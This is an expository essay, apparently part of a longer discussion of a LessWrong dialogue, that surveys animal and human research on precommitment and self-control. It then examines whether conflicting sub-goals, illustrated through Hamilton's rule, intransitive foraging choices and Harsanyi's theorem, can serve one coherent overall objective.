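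Like Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated agent, a pigeon can precommit without expecting to be tempted. It only has to learn what usually follows each option and prefer the larger reward when both rewards are still some time away.

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six pigeons a choice between a small amount of grain and a larger amount four seconds later, then added a delay of up to 12 seconds before both. All six birds chose the small reward when it was immediate, and all had switched to the large one by the time the added delay reached eight seconds. When the researchers removed the delay again, four birds went back to the small reward, but two kept choosing the large one. The experiment had lasted 11 months, so those two may have learned to wait.

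*Impulse control in pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974) gave stronger evidence of binding. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a lit key, and a larger amount later if it didn't. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a key of a different colour beforehand, which prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this key. They didn't peck it when it had no effect on the later option, so they weren't just pecking at any light. Ainslie later wrote in *Annotated Bibliography* that only a minority of birds learned to do this, but that their learning was robust. With only ten birds, the result is compatible with about 7% to 65% of pigeons being able to learn it.

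In 1969 David and Harriet Williams showed that pigeons keep pecking a lit key that signals food even when each peck cancels the food. Some of Ainslie's birds may therefore have preferred the large reward all along but been unable to stop pecking the tempting key. If so, the three that precommitted were protecting a stable preference from something like a reflex.

A pigeon can also commit itself by accepting a penalty. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), Green and Rachlin let pigeons choose in advance between two situations. Both offered a small early reward and a large later one, but in one a punishment followed the small reward. The longer the wait before the situations began, the more often the pigeons chose the one with the punishment. They still occasionally took the small reward and were punished, which left them worse off than if they had not committed themselves.

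A pigeon's usual preference for small, early rewards may not be a sign of impatience. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes three experiments in which pigeons chose the larger, later reward 3% of the time and rats chose it 20% of the time, although it provided three times as much food. Animals in such experiments respond to the delay before food and mostly ignore the delay after it. A pigeon that takes the small reward may have to wait just as long for the next trial, but it may not connect this wait with its choice.

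The way a choice is presented also affects whether pigeons wait for a larger reward. In *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) offered six pigeons a large reward after 60 seconds or a small one after 5 to 55 seconds. In an ordinary choice between two keys, the birds preferred the small reward. When the choice was between staying at a patch of food and leaving it, they mostly stayed, whichever reward staying brought and even when it took more effort. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that the birds stayed because this led to a light that signalled food, while leaving led to a light that never did. A bird can therefore look patient in one task and impulsive in another without any change in how it values delayed rewards.

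### Waiting for a better reward without binding

Many animals can wait for a better reward while a lesser one remains available, which is suppression rather than precommitment. Ainslie's *Willpower with and without effort* makes the same distinction for people, describing willpower as resisting a temptation at the time, without prior commitment.

An animal that chooses the larger of two piles of food may just be drawn to it, without suppressing any impulse, and may have no way to change its mind afterward. Beran, Evans and colleagues (2013) dealt with this problem in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) can wait, when they choose to*. After a chimpanzee chose the larger, later reward, the food accumulated gradually until the chimpanzee started eating. The choice counted as self-control only if the chimpanzee ended up with more than the smaller reward would have given it. The chimpanzees chose to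 wait and kept waiting, whereas capuchin monkeys, which had seemed patient when they only had to choose, did poorly when they had to keep waiting.

Chimpanzees also seem to make waiting easier by distracting themselves. Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore* describes a 2007 study by Theodore Evans and Michael Beran in which sweets piled up until the chimpanzee took them. The animals held out longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when the sweets were visible but out of reach. *Chimpanzee Cognitive Control* describes this as strategic, though sweets within reach may also just make a chimpanzee restless. Playing with a toy isn't precommitment, because the chimpanzee can still take the sweets, but it comes closer than simply holding still.

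In *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm*, Grosch and Neuringer (1981) adapted for pigeons the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments on young children, who could ring a bell to get a lesser treat at once or wait for a better one. Like the children, the pigeons waited less when they could see the food and more when they had something else to do.

Animals with very different brains can also wait for better food. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues put six cuttlefish in front of two transparent chambers. One opened immediately and held a piece of raw prawn, while the other opened later and held a live shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. A cuttlefish that took the prawn lost the shrimp. Each cuttlefish's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds, but they took the prawn when the shrimp's chamber never opened.

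In 2017 Stephanie Wendt and Tomer Czaczkes reported that individual garden ants could learn to walk past a drop of weak sugar solution to reach a sweeter drop further on. The ants may not have had to resist a desire, because ants that expect very sweet food often reject weaker food that they would otherwise drink. But it would also be hard for an observer to tell whether a person who walks past a vending machine on the way to a restaurant is resisting a desire.

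The largest comparison of species, published in 2014 by Evan MacLean and colleagues, tested 567 animals from 36 species of birds and mammals. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching for the food it could see. In the other task, the animal saw food move to a new hiding place and had to search there instead of where it had found food before. Species with larger brains generally did better.

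This result is weak evidence about how coherent an animal's values are, though it is often cited as evidence about self-control. An animal that bumps into the transparent tube and one that goes round it both want the food, but the second is better at stopping a movement that doesn't work. Brain size doesn't fully determine how well an animal does. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as great apes on the task, despite having much smaller brains.

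An animal may also learn to wait the way it learns any other habit. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes a simulated animal that at first mostly took an immediate reward. It sometimes waited by chance and got something better, and eventually it learned to wait routinely, without a plan or any idea that it was resisting something. Success in one task also does not imply a general ability. Parrish et al. (2018) gave the same monkeys two tests of self-control, one in which food accumulated and one in which they could exchange food for something better, and found no significant correlation between their scores.

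### Binding and willpower compared in people

Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, compared precommitment with willpower directly. Male participants rated erotic pictures, and the researchers used the ones each man rated slightly above neutral as small rewards and his favourites as large ones. A small reward was available immediately, and a large one came after a delay. All trials lasted equally long, so a man gained nothing by taking the small reward except seeing it sooner. There were four tasks:

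| Task | What he decided at the start | Whether he could take the small reward while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | nothing | yes |
| Choice | small reward now or large reward later | no |
| Precommitment | whether to remove the small reward | only if he hadn't removed it |
| Opt-out | whether to wait, without being bound | yes |

In the opt-out task, some men said they would wait and then took the small reward, and they did so more often when the delay was longer. Such preference reversals give people a reason to bind themselves. In a first study of 58 men and a smaller brain-scanner study, the men chose the large reward more often when they could precommit than in the willpower or opt-out tasks. In the first study they also chose it more often than in the choice task, but in the second that difference was too small to rule out chance. The choice task also removed the small reward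 once a man had chosen to wait, so much of the benefit of precommitment may come from not being tempted during the delay.

More impulsive men gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 in the first study and 0.50 in the second. The way Crockett and colleagues measured this probably exaggerates the link. They measured impulsiveness by how often a man took the small reward in the willpower task, and calculated his gain by comparing the precommitment task with the average of the other three, including the willpower task. A man who did badly in the willpower task by chance would look both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment. Also, a man who nearly always waited had little room to improve.

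*Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design to test whether precommitment helps people choose something that takes effort. Fifty-nine men could see a less attractive picture without effort or a more attractive one by squeezing a handgrip two, four or six times. In half the trials, they could precommit by removing the less attractive picture first. They did so 52% of the time, and they got the better picture in 83% of trials with this option, compared with 79% of trials without it. In a second task, which required waiting instead of squeezing, they precommitted 49% of the time, and the option raised their success rate from 71% to 77%.

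These men had little need to protect themselves from temptation. After choosing the better picture, they gave up in only 0.5% of ordinary effort trials and 1.7% of ordinary waiting trials, and most never gave up. They also precommitted more when they valued the better picture much more than the free one, which is when they should have been least tempted. Studer and colleagues conclude that the men were increasing their motivation by removing a competing attraction, not guarding against weakness.

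If that is right, someone can bind himself without a preference reversal, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does when she avoids a restaurant with cake she wouldn't eat. But the evidence that the men rarely gave in is clearer than the evidence that they didn't fear giving in. Studer and colleagues assumed that this fear would make people precommit more often as the small reward became more attractive relative to the large one. A person might instead consider how much he would lose by giving in, and precommit most often when the large reward is much better. Kurth-Nelson and Redish predict this pattern from a model that involves preference reversals. Precommitting also carried no penalty, so some men may have removed the small picture because they had no use for it.

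*Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* tested precommitment with money and longer delays. Participants chose, for example, between a guaranteed 10 Swiss francs in 68 days and the option to decide later. If they waited, the researchers contacted them after 28 days and let them choose between 7 francs that day and 10 francs in another 40 days. Mild electrical stimulation of the front of the brain made people better at judging how sure they were of their choices, and also more willing to commit in advance. This suggests that people commit in advance partly because they know their preferences might change.

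### Deadlines, savings accounts and cigarettes

In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported on a study outside the laboratory, in which 51 students in a course chose their own deadlines for three papers. Students lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late and gained nothing by handing it in early. Choosing the last day of the course for all three papers would have kept their options open, but only about a quarter did so. Another class, whose teacher set evenly spaced deadlines, got slightly higher grades, averaging about 89 compared with 86.

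Ariely and Wertenbroch then paid 60 people to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest, and those who set their own deadlines came in between. People knew they would put things off, but not how best to prevent it. But in 2020 Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman reported that although many students in their experiment wanted to set themselves deadlines, those deadlines didn't make them more likely to finish.

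The best-known test of precommitment with savings took place in the Philippines. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported that a bank had offered 710 customers an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so its only advantage was the restriction. About 28% opened one. A year later, average savings among everyone who had received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. Women whose answers to questions about money showed preference reversals were more likely to open an account. But about half of all the customers who opened one made no deposits after the first.

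In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described a similar account for smokers in the Philippines. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but those offered it were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it made about 27% of them quit. The difference was still there in a surprise test six months later, when no money was at risk.

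Studer and colleagues mention an experiment by Heather Royer and others in which a company first paid its employees to use a gym and then let them stake some of their earnings on continuing. Those who staked money went 25% more often than those who didn't. This comparison doesn't show how much the stake helped, because people who already expected to keep exercising risked the least by accepting it. The savings and smoking experiments avoid this problem by comparing everyone who received an offer, whether or not they accepted it, with people who received none.

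### How many people want to be bound, and how many fail

Most people turn down a commitment that could cost them money when they have an alternative. In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues offered American employees and their friends and relatives one of several programmes to quit smoking. One kind paid about $800 for quitting, and 90% accepted it. The other required a $150 deposit, which people got back with another $650 if they quit, and fewer than 14% accepted it. The deposit seemed to work better for people who would have accepted either programme, but far more people quit under the rewards because so many more took part.

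People are also reluctant to pay even small amounts to commit themselves to a plan. In a 2015 experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, people planned how to divide tedious work between two dates and could make it more likely that they would have to stick to their plan. Most wanted this when it was free, but very few did when it cost 25 cents. However, in 2019 Frank Schilbach reported that more than half of the Indian rickshaw drivers he studied would give up money to receive payments that depended on their being sober.

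Low demand for commitment doesn't show that people's preferences are consistent, because the people who need it may not realise they do. In 2020 Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied shoppers who ordered groceries in advance and could change their order on delivery. Around half wanted to commit to their first order when given the option. But shoppers who had been inconsistent, changing their earlier orders, were less likely to want this than those who had kept to them.

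Some people who bind themselves end up worse off. In a study published in 2020, Anett John offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular payments and let them choose their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose on average, but 55% of those who joined broke the contract. She thinks many chose penalties too small to change their behavior but large enough to hurt them. In 2021 Liang Bai and colleagues found a similar problem among people with high blood pressure in rural India. Many paid in advance for commitments to visit a doctor, then didn't go and lost their money. The contracts had no detectable effect on visits or health.

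People who accept a commitment may not want to be bound at all. In 2022 Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. A typical contract offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A member who chose the conditional $80 could lose money but not gain any, so economists would normally read that choice as a wish to be bound. Many members chose it, and the contracts made people exercise more.

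But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid the $80 only if the member went to the gym fewer than a certain number of times. Hardly anyone needs help to go less, yet about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Some may have misunderstood the offer, thought the researchers wanted them to accept, or chosen almost at random.

Other results from the same experiment support this reading. Members who accepted the contracts were hardly more inconsistent over time than those who declined, and hardly more aware of any inconsistency. Carrera and colleagues also gave some members information to make them more aware of their inconsistency. This reduced demand for the contracts, though it should have increased demand if people wanted them because they foresaw their own lapses. The information may have made members realise that they would probably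 fail and lose the $80.

Not every commitment is a mistake. A smoker who pays money into an account for six months has had plenty of time to think about it, while a gym member answering a series of questions about unfamiliar contracts has not. But accepting a contract once is weak evidence of what someone wants, even when it could cost them money. The evidence would be stronger if the person also refused the opposite contract and made the same choice again later.

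### Whether making a goal public helps

In a field experiment published in 2017, Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker let people agree to lose money if they didn't do a particular thing. Significantly more people agreed when others would learn of their decision. Exley and Naecker suggest that some people commit to show others what they are like, and such people may not expect to be tempted at all.

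Announcing a goal can also make people less likely to pursue it. In 2009 Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported experiments with students who intended to do things that would help them achieve an identity they wanted, such as reading law journals to become a lawyer. When someone else took notice of the intention, the students worked less on it, but only if they were strongly committed to the identity. In another experiment, having someone notice the intention made students feel that they were already closer to the identity.

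Larger reviews mostly point the other way. In 2017 Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage combined 141 papers on setting goals and found that goals had a larger effect when people set them publicly. In 2016 Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments that encouraged people to check their progress, and found a larger effect when people reported the results or made them public. These comparisons are mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that publicity caused the larger effects.

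The findings may be compatible, because expecting to report back may help people follow through, while only announcing an ambition may do little or even harm. Someone who tells a friend she plans to take up running has a reason to run if the friend will ask about it every week. If the friend just says "how impressive" and never mentions it again, the praise may already have given her part of what she wanted.

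### Whether precommitment is distinctively human

Some pigeons can precommit, in the limited sense of giving up a later option in favour of a larger, later reward, but only after long training and with keys that an experimenter provided. People can invent new ways to bind themselves. A student can do so by giving his train pass to a neighbour, without first having missed dozens of exams.

Some evidence suggests that people use different brain processes from other animals when they precommit. In the scanner, Crockett and colleagues found that an area at the side of the frontal pole, just behind the forehead, was more active when men made a binding choice than when they made the same choice without being bound. This area has also been linked to judging one's own confidence. In 2014 Franz-Xaver Neubert and colleagues compared the connections of frontal areas in humans and macaques and found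 no clear counterpart to this area in macaques. Pigeons can precommit without it, so it isn't necessary for every kind of precommitment, but it may help people foresee their own lapses.

A good test of foresight in animals would be to give them a new way to bind themselves and see whether they use it the first time. Researchers could give a chimpanzee that has learned to wait for sweets a box that locks for ten minutes when she closes it. If she put the sweets in the box before she got hungry, but not when waiting would bring no better reward, she would be acting roughly like the dieter who asks a colleague to take the cake away. The experiments with toys show that chimpanzees can make waiting easier once it has begun, but not that they prepare for it.

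### What kept commitments show about the rest of a person's conduct

The human in the LessWrong dialogue admitted that public precommitments are few but took them as evidence that people can generally put one aim above many passing desires. These precommitments show that people can sometimes do this, but it is hard to generalize from a few successes to the rest of a person's life.

People may choose to commit to goals they already expect to reach, and they may remember their successes better than their failures. Suppose a man makes 100 resolutions and keeps 20. If he remembers 15 of those and 15 of the 80 he broke, he will think he keeps half his resolutions, when he keeps a fifth. His friends may make the same mistake, because a marathon he finished comes up in conversation more often than one he gave up on.

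Studies that follow people from the start avoid this problem. In 1989 John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli reported on 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. After a week, 77% were still keeping them, but after two years only 19% were. Most of these resolutions had no binding device. People reported their own success, so the true figures may be lower. The results can make human self-control look impressive or hopeless, depending on whether someone cites only the people who succeeded or only those who failed.

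Asking people what they are doing at unpredictable moments, without waiting for them to make a resolution, is an even better method. In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues gave 205 adults in Germany devices that signalled several times a day for a week, and collected reports of 7,827 desires. People said that nearly half of these desires conflicted at least somewhat with another goal. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70% of those they didn't. They may have been reluctant to admit giving in, and some of the desires they resisted may have been weak. Still, the study supports the claim that people often suppress desires in everyday life, and it is much stronger evidence than a few examples of people running marathons.

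But the survey doesn't show that people suppress desires in pursuit of one consistent goal. A woman might resist a nap on Monday to finish a report, then resist working on the report on Tuesday to get some sleep. The survey would count both as successful self-control, whether she was following a sensible plan or giving way to a different goal each day.

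## Whether conflicting sub-goals can serve one overall objective

The woman who gives up a nap to work on her report on Monday, and gives up work on the report to sleep on Tuesday, can suppress either desire. In the LessWrong dialogue, the human took this kind of self-control as proof that the human values one consistent thing. The ant reasoned similarly from its willingness to die for the queen.

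### Why being able to suppress any desire doesn't imply a single value

The human's argument moves from a claim about each desire to a claim about all of them together:

1. For every desire, there is something for which the human would suppress it.
2. So there is something for which the human would suppress every desire.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Every child in a school has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child there. Logicians write the first kind of claim as ∀x∃y ("for every x there is a y") and the second as ∃y∀x ("there is a single y that works for every x").

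Suppose a man has one free evening. He could stay at home for comfort, visit a friend in hospital out of loyalty, or go to a colleague's party out of pride, to show that he doesn't mind that the colleague won the promotion he wanted. He would rather visit his friend than stay at home, so loyalty overrides comfort. He would rather go to the party than visit his friend, so pride overrides loyalty. But if visiting hours are over and he has to choose between the party and home, he stays at home, so comfort overrides pride.

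The man can suppress each of his three desires for the sake of another, but he would not suppress all three for anything. His preferences form a cycle, like the cyclist's, so no utility function can represent them.

The man could reply that the stakes vary. Someone might put loyalty first when a friend is seriously ill and comfort first when the friend has a cold, without having cyclic preferences. This reply works for many everyday examples of conflicting wants, but not for his, because the friend, the party and the sofa are the same in all three comparisons.

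A simpler explanation is that one desire gives way to another because it is weaker. If the man visits his friend, he may just want to see his friend more than he wants to stay warm. He doesn't need a further aim that both desires serve.

The argument would be stronger if the human could name one thing, such as money, that he would accept in exchange for giving up any of his desires. Suppose the man would give up the evening at home for £30, the visit for £40 and the party for £50. These prices rank his three desires, but his choices may not follow that ranking. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but set a higher price on the second. So even a person who can put a price on everything he wants may not have a consistent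 ranking.

### Aristotle's step from many ends to one

Philosophers have accused Aristotle of the same mistake. His *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by saying that every craft, inquiry, action and choice seems to aim at some good, and that people are therefore right to describe the good as what everything aims at.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe accepted that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but objected that this doesn't mean they all stop in the same place. Suppose a woman saves money to buy a boat so that she can sail, and learns Italian so that she can talk to her grandmother. Her reasons for saving may stop at sailing, while her reasons for learning Italian stop at her grandmother's company. Peter Geach made the same objection in the essay *History of a Fallacy*.

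One defense of Aristotle is that he didn't draw this conclusion. Soon after the opening, he says that *if* we want some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it, that end must be the highest good. A few chapters later, he allows that there may be several such ends. On this reading, he starts with a hypothesis and supports it later with other arguments, such as the claim that people choose happiness for itself and never for the sake of anything else.

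J. L. Ackrill offered another reply in a 1974 lecture. He argued that Aristotle understood happiness as a life that includes everything worth wanting for its own sake, not as one good that competes with the others. The woman can then want to sail both for its own sake and as part of a good life. Several separate ends are always parts of a compound end.

Ackrill's reply would also suit the human in the dialogue, who talks about suppressing parts of a value to get more of the whole. But anyone can combine several ends and call the result one end. If the woman wants a life that contains both sailing and her grandmother, she still needs a way to rank different mixtures of the two to decide what to do on a Sunday when she has time for only one. Similarly, the man could say that he wants a life with comfort, loyalty and pride, and his preferences for the evening would still form a cycle.

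### Suppressing every desire at once

The human in the dialogue also made the stronger claim of being able to suppress every desire at once. Taken literally, this can't be right, at least if the human does it for a reason. Suppose someone sits still all day and refuses to eat, talk or sleep, to prove that she can. She is acting on her desire to prove it, so she has suppressed every desire but one.

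Suppressing every desire but one is still stronger evidence of coherence than suppressing desires one at a time. If one of the man's three desires could override the other two, the three couldn't form a cycle. A hunger striker comes close to having such a desire when she puts her cause above food, comfort, her family and her life.

But having one supreme desire doesn't put the others in order. On an evening when her cause isn't at stake, the hunger striker could have the same cyclic preferences as the man. Her supreme desire may also change. This year she would die for the cause, and in ten years she may abandon it to nurse her son. Even if some desire wins on each occasion, concluding that the same one always wins would repeat the earlier mistake.

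The word "can" also weakens the claim. A person may be able to hold her hand in a flame, but we can't infer anything about her values from that until she has a reason to do it. As the human says elsewhere in the dialogue, what matters is how people behave.

### The ant's sacrifice and Hamilton's rule

In 2008, Adam Tofilski and colleagues described a Brazilian ant species, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close the nest entrance with sand every evening. Between one and eight workers stay outside to finish the job, and they usually die. Yet workers of most ant species also run from danger, so staying alive and protecting the colony are sub-goals that sometimes conflict.

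Conflicting sub-goals can serve one overall objective even if the agent trades them off differently in different circumstances. But the agent has to make the same trade-off whenever the circumstances are the same, and a single ranking has to account for all its trade-offs.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave an example of such a ranking in 1964, when he worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. In its simplest form, his rule says that selection favours the act if

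rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r measures how closely they are related. If a queen ant has mated with only one male, r between a worker and her sister is 3/4. A male ant has only one set of genes, so all his daughters get the same genes from him, and on average they share half of what they get from their mother. If the sisters have different fathers, r is 1/4.

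Suppose a spider threatens a young queen who is a worker's sister. The worker can run away or drive the spider off and die. In many species workers can lay eggs that become males, so suppose she would have three sons if she survived. With invented numbers, Hamilton's rule gives:

| Situation | r | b | rb | c | Favoured act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spider is outside the nest | 3/4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | run |
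| The spider is beside the young queen | 3/4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | fight |
| The same, but the sisters have different fathers | 1/4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | run |
| The spider is outside, and the worker can't lay eggs | 3/4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | fight |

An observer who saw only the first two rows might say that the worker values her life on one day and the young queen on the next. But one quantity, rb − c, accounts for all four rows. She fights when it is above zero and runs when it is below. (The last row assumes that b already allows for the help the colony loses when she dies.)

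The formula specifies in advance which circumstances matter, so an ant's behavior can fail to fit it. For example, if r, b and c are the same on Monday and Tuesday, a worker that fights on Monday and runs on Tuesday doesn't fit the formula.

There is some evidence that ants take more risks when they have less to lose. In 2008 Dawid Moroń and colleagues used carbon dioxide to shorten the life expectancy of some *Myrmica* workers, and these workers were more likely to do the dangerous work outside the nest. An ant that will die soon anyway loses less by dying early, so under Hamilton's rule, selection favours this change. The result doesn't show that ants follow the rule exactly.

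Suppose an ant drops a seed to rescue a larva, leaves the larva behind to save itself, and risks its life to recover the seed. The seed, the larva and the danger are the same each time. The ant ranks the larva above the seed, its life above the larva, and the seed above its life. No objective that depends only on the seed, the larva and the ant's life fits all three choices, although each choice looks sensible on its own.

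The ant's sacrifice is therefore compatible with one overall objective but isn't evidence of one. To get evidence, a researcher would have to check that the ant's trade-offs are consistent across many situations. The same goes for the human, who has the further difficulty of not knowing what the formula might be.

### Whose objective it is

Even if Hamilton's rule fits everything an ant does, the ant may not care about its relatives' offspring. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes using the word "goal" to describe what causes an animal to act from using it to describe why its behaviour evolved. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may explain this by saying the workers want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks this is a useful metaphor for how the behaviour evolved, but not a plausible account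 of what makes a bee eat the eggs, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to really want anything.

The cue an animal responds to can differ from the benefit it gets by responding. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. Plankton under a lamp would move to keep the light constant even if this brought them closer to a fish.

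In 2009 Francesca Barbero and colleagues reported that a butterfly whose young live in the nests of *Myrmica* ants imitates the sounds of a queen. Workers treat the intruder like a queen, although it eats food that their own relatives need. This would be a serious mistake if the workers valued their inclusive fitness. More probably, they respond to certain sounds and smells, and doing so usually helps their relatives. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) explains some bad decisions as side effects of rules that perform well overall.

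Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson for whether an animal has a goal of its own. A rat learns to press a lever for food and then learns to dislike the food. If it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Dickinson also required the animal to learn that its action causes the reward. Okasha considers this second requirement too strict and prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires.

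Flexible behaviour can look more planned than it is. A *Portia* spider, which hunts other spiders, looks around and then takes a detour to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way. According to Okasha, experiments show that the spider chooses each turn by whether it sees horizontal lines.

Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose. Finding food, keeping warm and mating must all contribute to one end, which is usually the organism's fitness. An organism can lack this unity. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat the ant. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant still forages in ways that help it survive, so it behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

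An animal's own genes can have a similar effect. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. Far fewer sperm survive, but all of them carry that X. The fly's sperm production therefore benefits one chromosome while hindering the reproduction that its courtship serves. Okasha thinks organisms usually suppress such conflicts well enough for biologists to treat each organism as unified.

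An uninfected ant therefore has more unity of purpose than an infected one, but only in the sense that its traits evolved because they helped spread its genes. Most humans have this unity too. If it gives the ant the overall objective of spreading its genes, it gives humans the same objective. A woman who uses contraception because she wants to spend her thirties sailing clearly doesn't have that objective, so we can't assume that the ant does.

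Okasha also describes unity of purpose in human agents. A person's goals should support one another, or at least not clearly conflict, and the person's actions should further those goals. Minor lapses don't matter, but if someone is too disunified, we can no longer say what they are trying to achieve. Okasha doesn't claim that biological unity produces psychological unity. He mentions the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that genes from a person's mother and father create separate selves that often conflict, but calls it speculative and takes no side.

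Some biologists doubt that fitness is a suitable overall objective even for describing evolution. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that population geneticists have a low opinion of the idea that natural selection maximises fitness, though biologists in other fields still often treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise it. One difficulty is that the simple calculation with Hamilton's rule assumes that costs and benefits can be added together. If two ants together can drive off a spider but one alone achieves nothing, the best choice for each depends on what the other does, which makes it harder to describe either as maximising a quantity of its own.

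### When the best strategy produces a cycle

An animal can also serve a single objective perfectly and still have intransitive preferences. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed this with a mathematical model. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes an animal that must choose among three ways to forage to survive the winter. All three provide equally nutritious food, but they differ in the chance of finding it and the risk of meeting a predator. When the animal is neither full nor starving, the strategy that maximises its fitness includes intransitive choices. Houston and colleagues explain that an option can affect a choice even when the animal doesn't take it, because having it available may protect the animal against a run of bad luck.

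A smaller invented example shows how this works. A bird has to get through two days. It can survive one hungry day but not two. There are three places to forage:

| Place | Finds food | Stays hungry but survives | Is killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Field | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Shore | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Only two of the places are open, the same two on both days. If the bird eats on the first day, it should spend the second in the safer place. If it doesn't, it should go where it is most likely to find food.

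Suppose the hedge and the field are open. If the bird starts in the hedge, it has a 40% chance of eating, and can then stay in the hedge in complete safety. It has a 60% chance of going hungry, and then a 60% chance of finding food in the field. Its chance of surviving is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. If it starts in the field, its chance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 78%, so it should choose the field. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

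| Open places | Chance of surviving with each first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge and field | hedge 76%, field 78% | field |
| Field and shore | field 78%, shore 79.2% | shore |
| Hedge and shore | hedge 88%, shore 87.2% | hedge |

The bird should prefer the field to the hedge, the shore to the field, and the hedge to the shore. It is equally hungry each time, unlike the starlings, whose apparent inconsistency came from changes in hunger. The cycle comes from what the bird can do tomorrow. The hedge is a better place to start when the bird can fall back on the shore, where a hungry bird has an 80% chance of finding food, than when it can fall back only on the field.

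The cycle should disappear if all three places will be open on the second day, whichever two are open on the first. The bird's chance of surviving is then 88% if it starts in the hedge, 87.2% on the shore and 84% in the field, whatever the alternative. A researcher can therefore rule out insurance as the explanation if an animal's choices still form a cycle when today's options don't affect tomorrow's.

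McNamara, Trimmer and Houston reach a similar conclusion in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* about an animal that has to decide whether to eat what is available now or wait for something better. BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* explains that the best choices can form a cycle for certain foods, depending on how nutritious they are and how likely each is to appear or vanish. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. House B may be a better choice than house A when only those two are available. But because each house takes a different amount of time to renovate, the best plan may be to buy A when there is also a third.

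Veit concludes that we should judge the whole strategy and not the single choice. The bird's strategy has a valid utility function, with 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. Its choices look inconsistent only if we assume that "going to the hedge" has the same value whatever other options are available. Not every cycle can be justified this way. The same argument would apply to the man with the free evening only if the option he turns down today affected what he can do tomorrow, and nothing in the example suggests that it does.

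The models also show that the ant could fail a test of transitivity and still serve one objective. If a researcher offered it three foods in pairs and it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, the researcher would need to know what the ant had learned to expect before concluding that its values are incoherent.

### A person as a group of sub-agents

The human in the dialogue experiences many separate values. We can model the person as a group and each value as a member with its own utility function, and then ask when the group would behave like one agent.

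The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this in 1955. He had a society of people in mind, but the mathematics also applies to the parts of one person. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each member's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity and independence.
2. So do the preferences of the group as a whole.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

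The members and the group must also agree on the probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with the same weights in every choice. If the group also prefers any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none, all the weights are positive.

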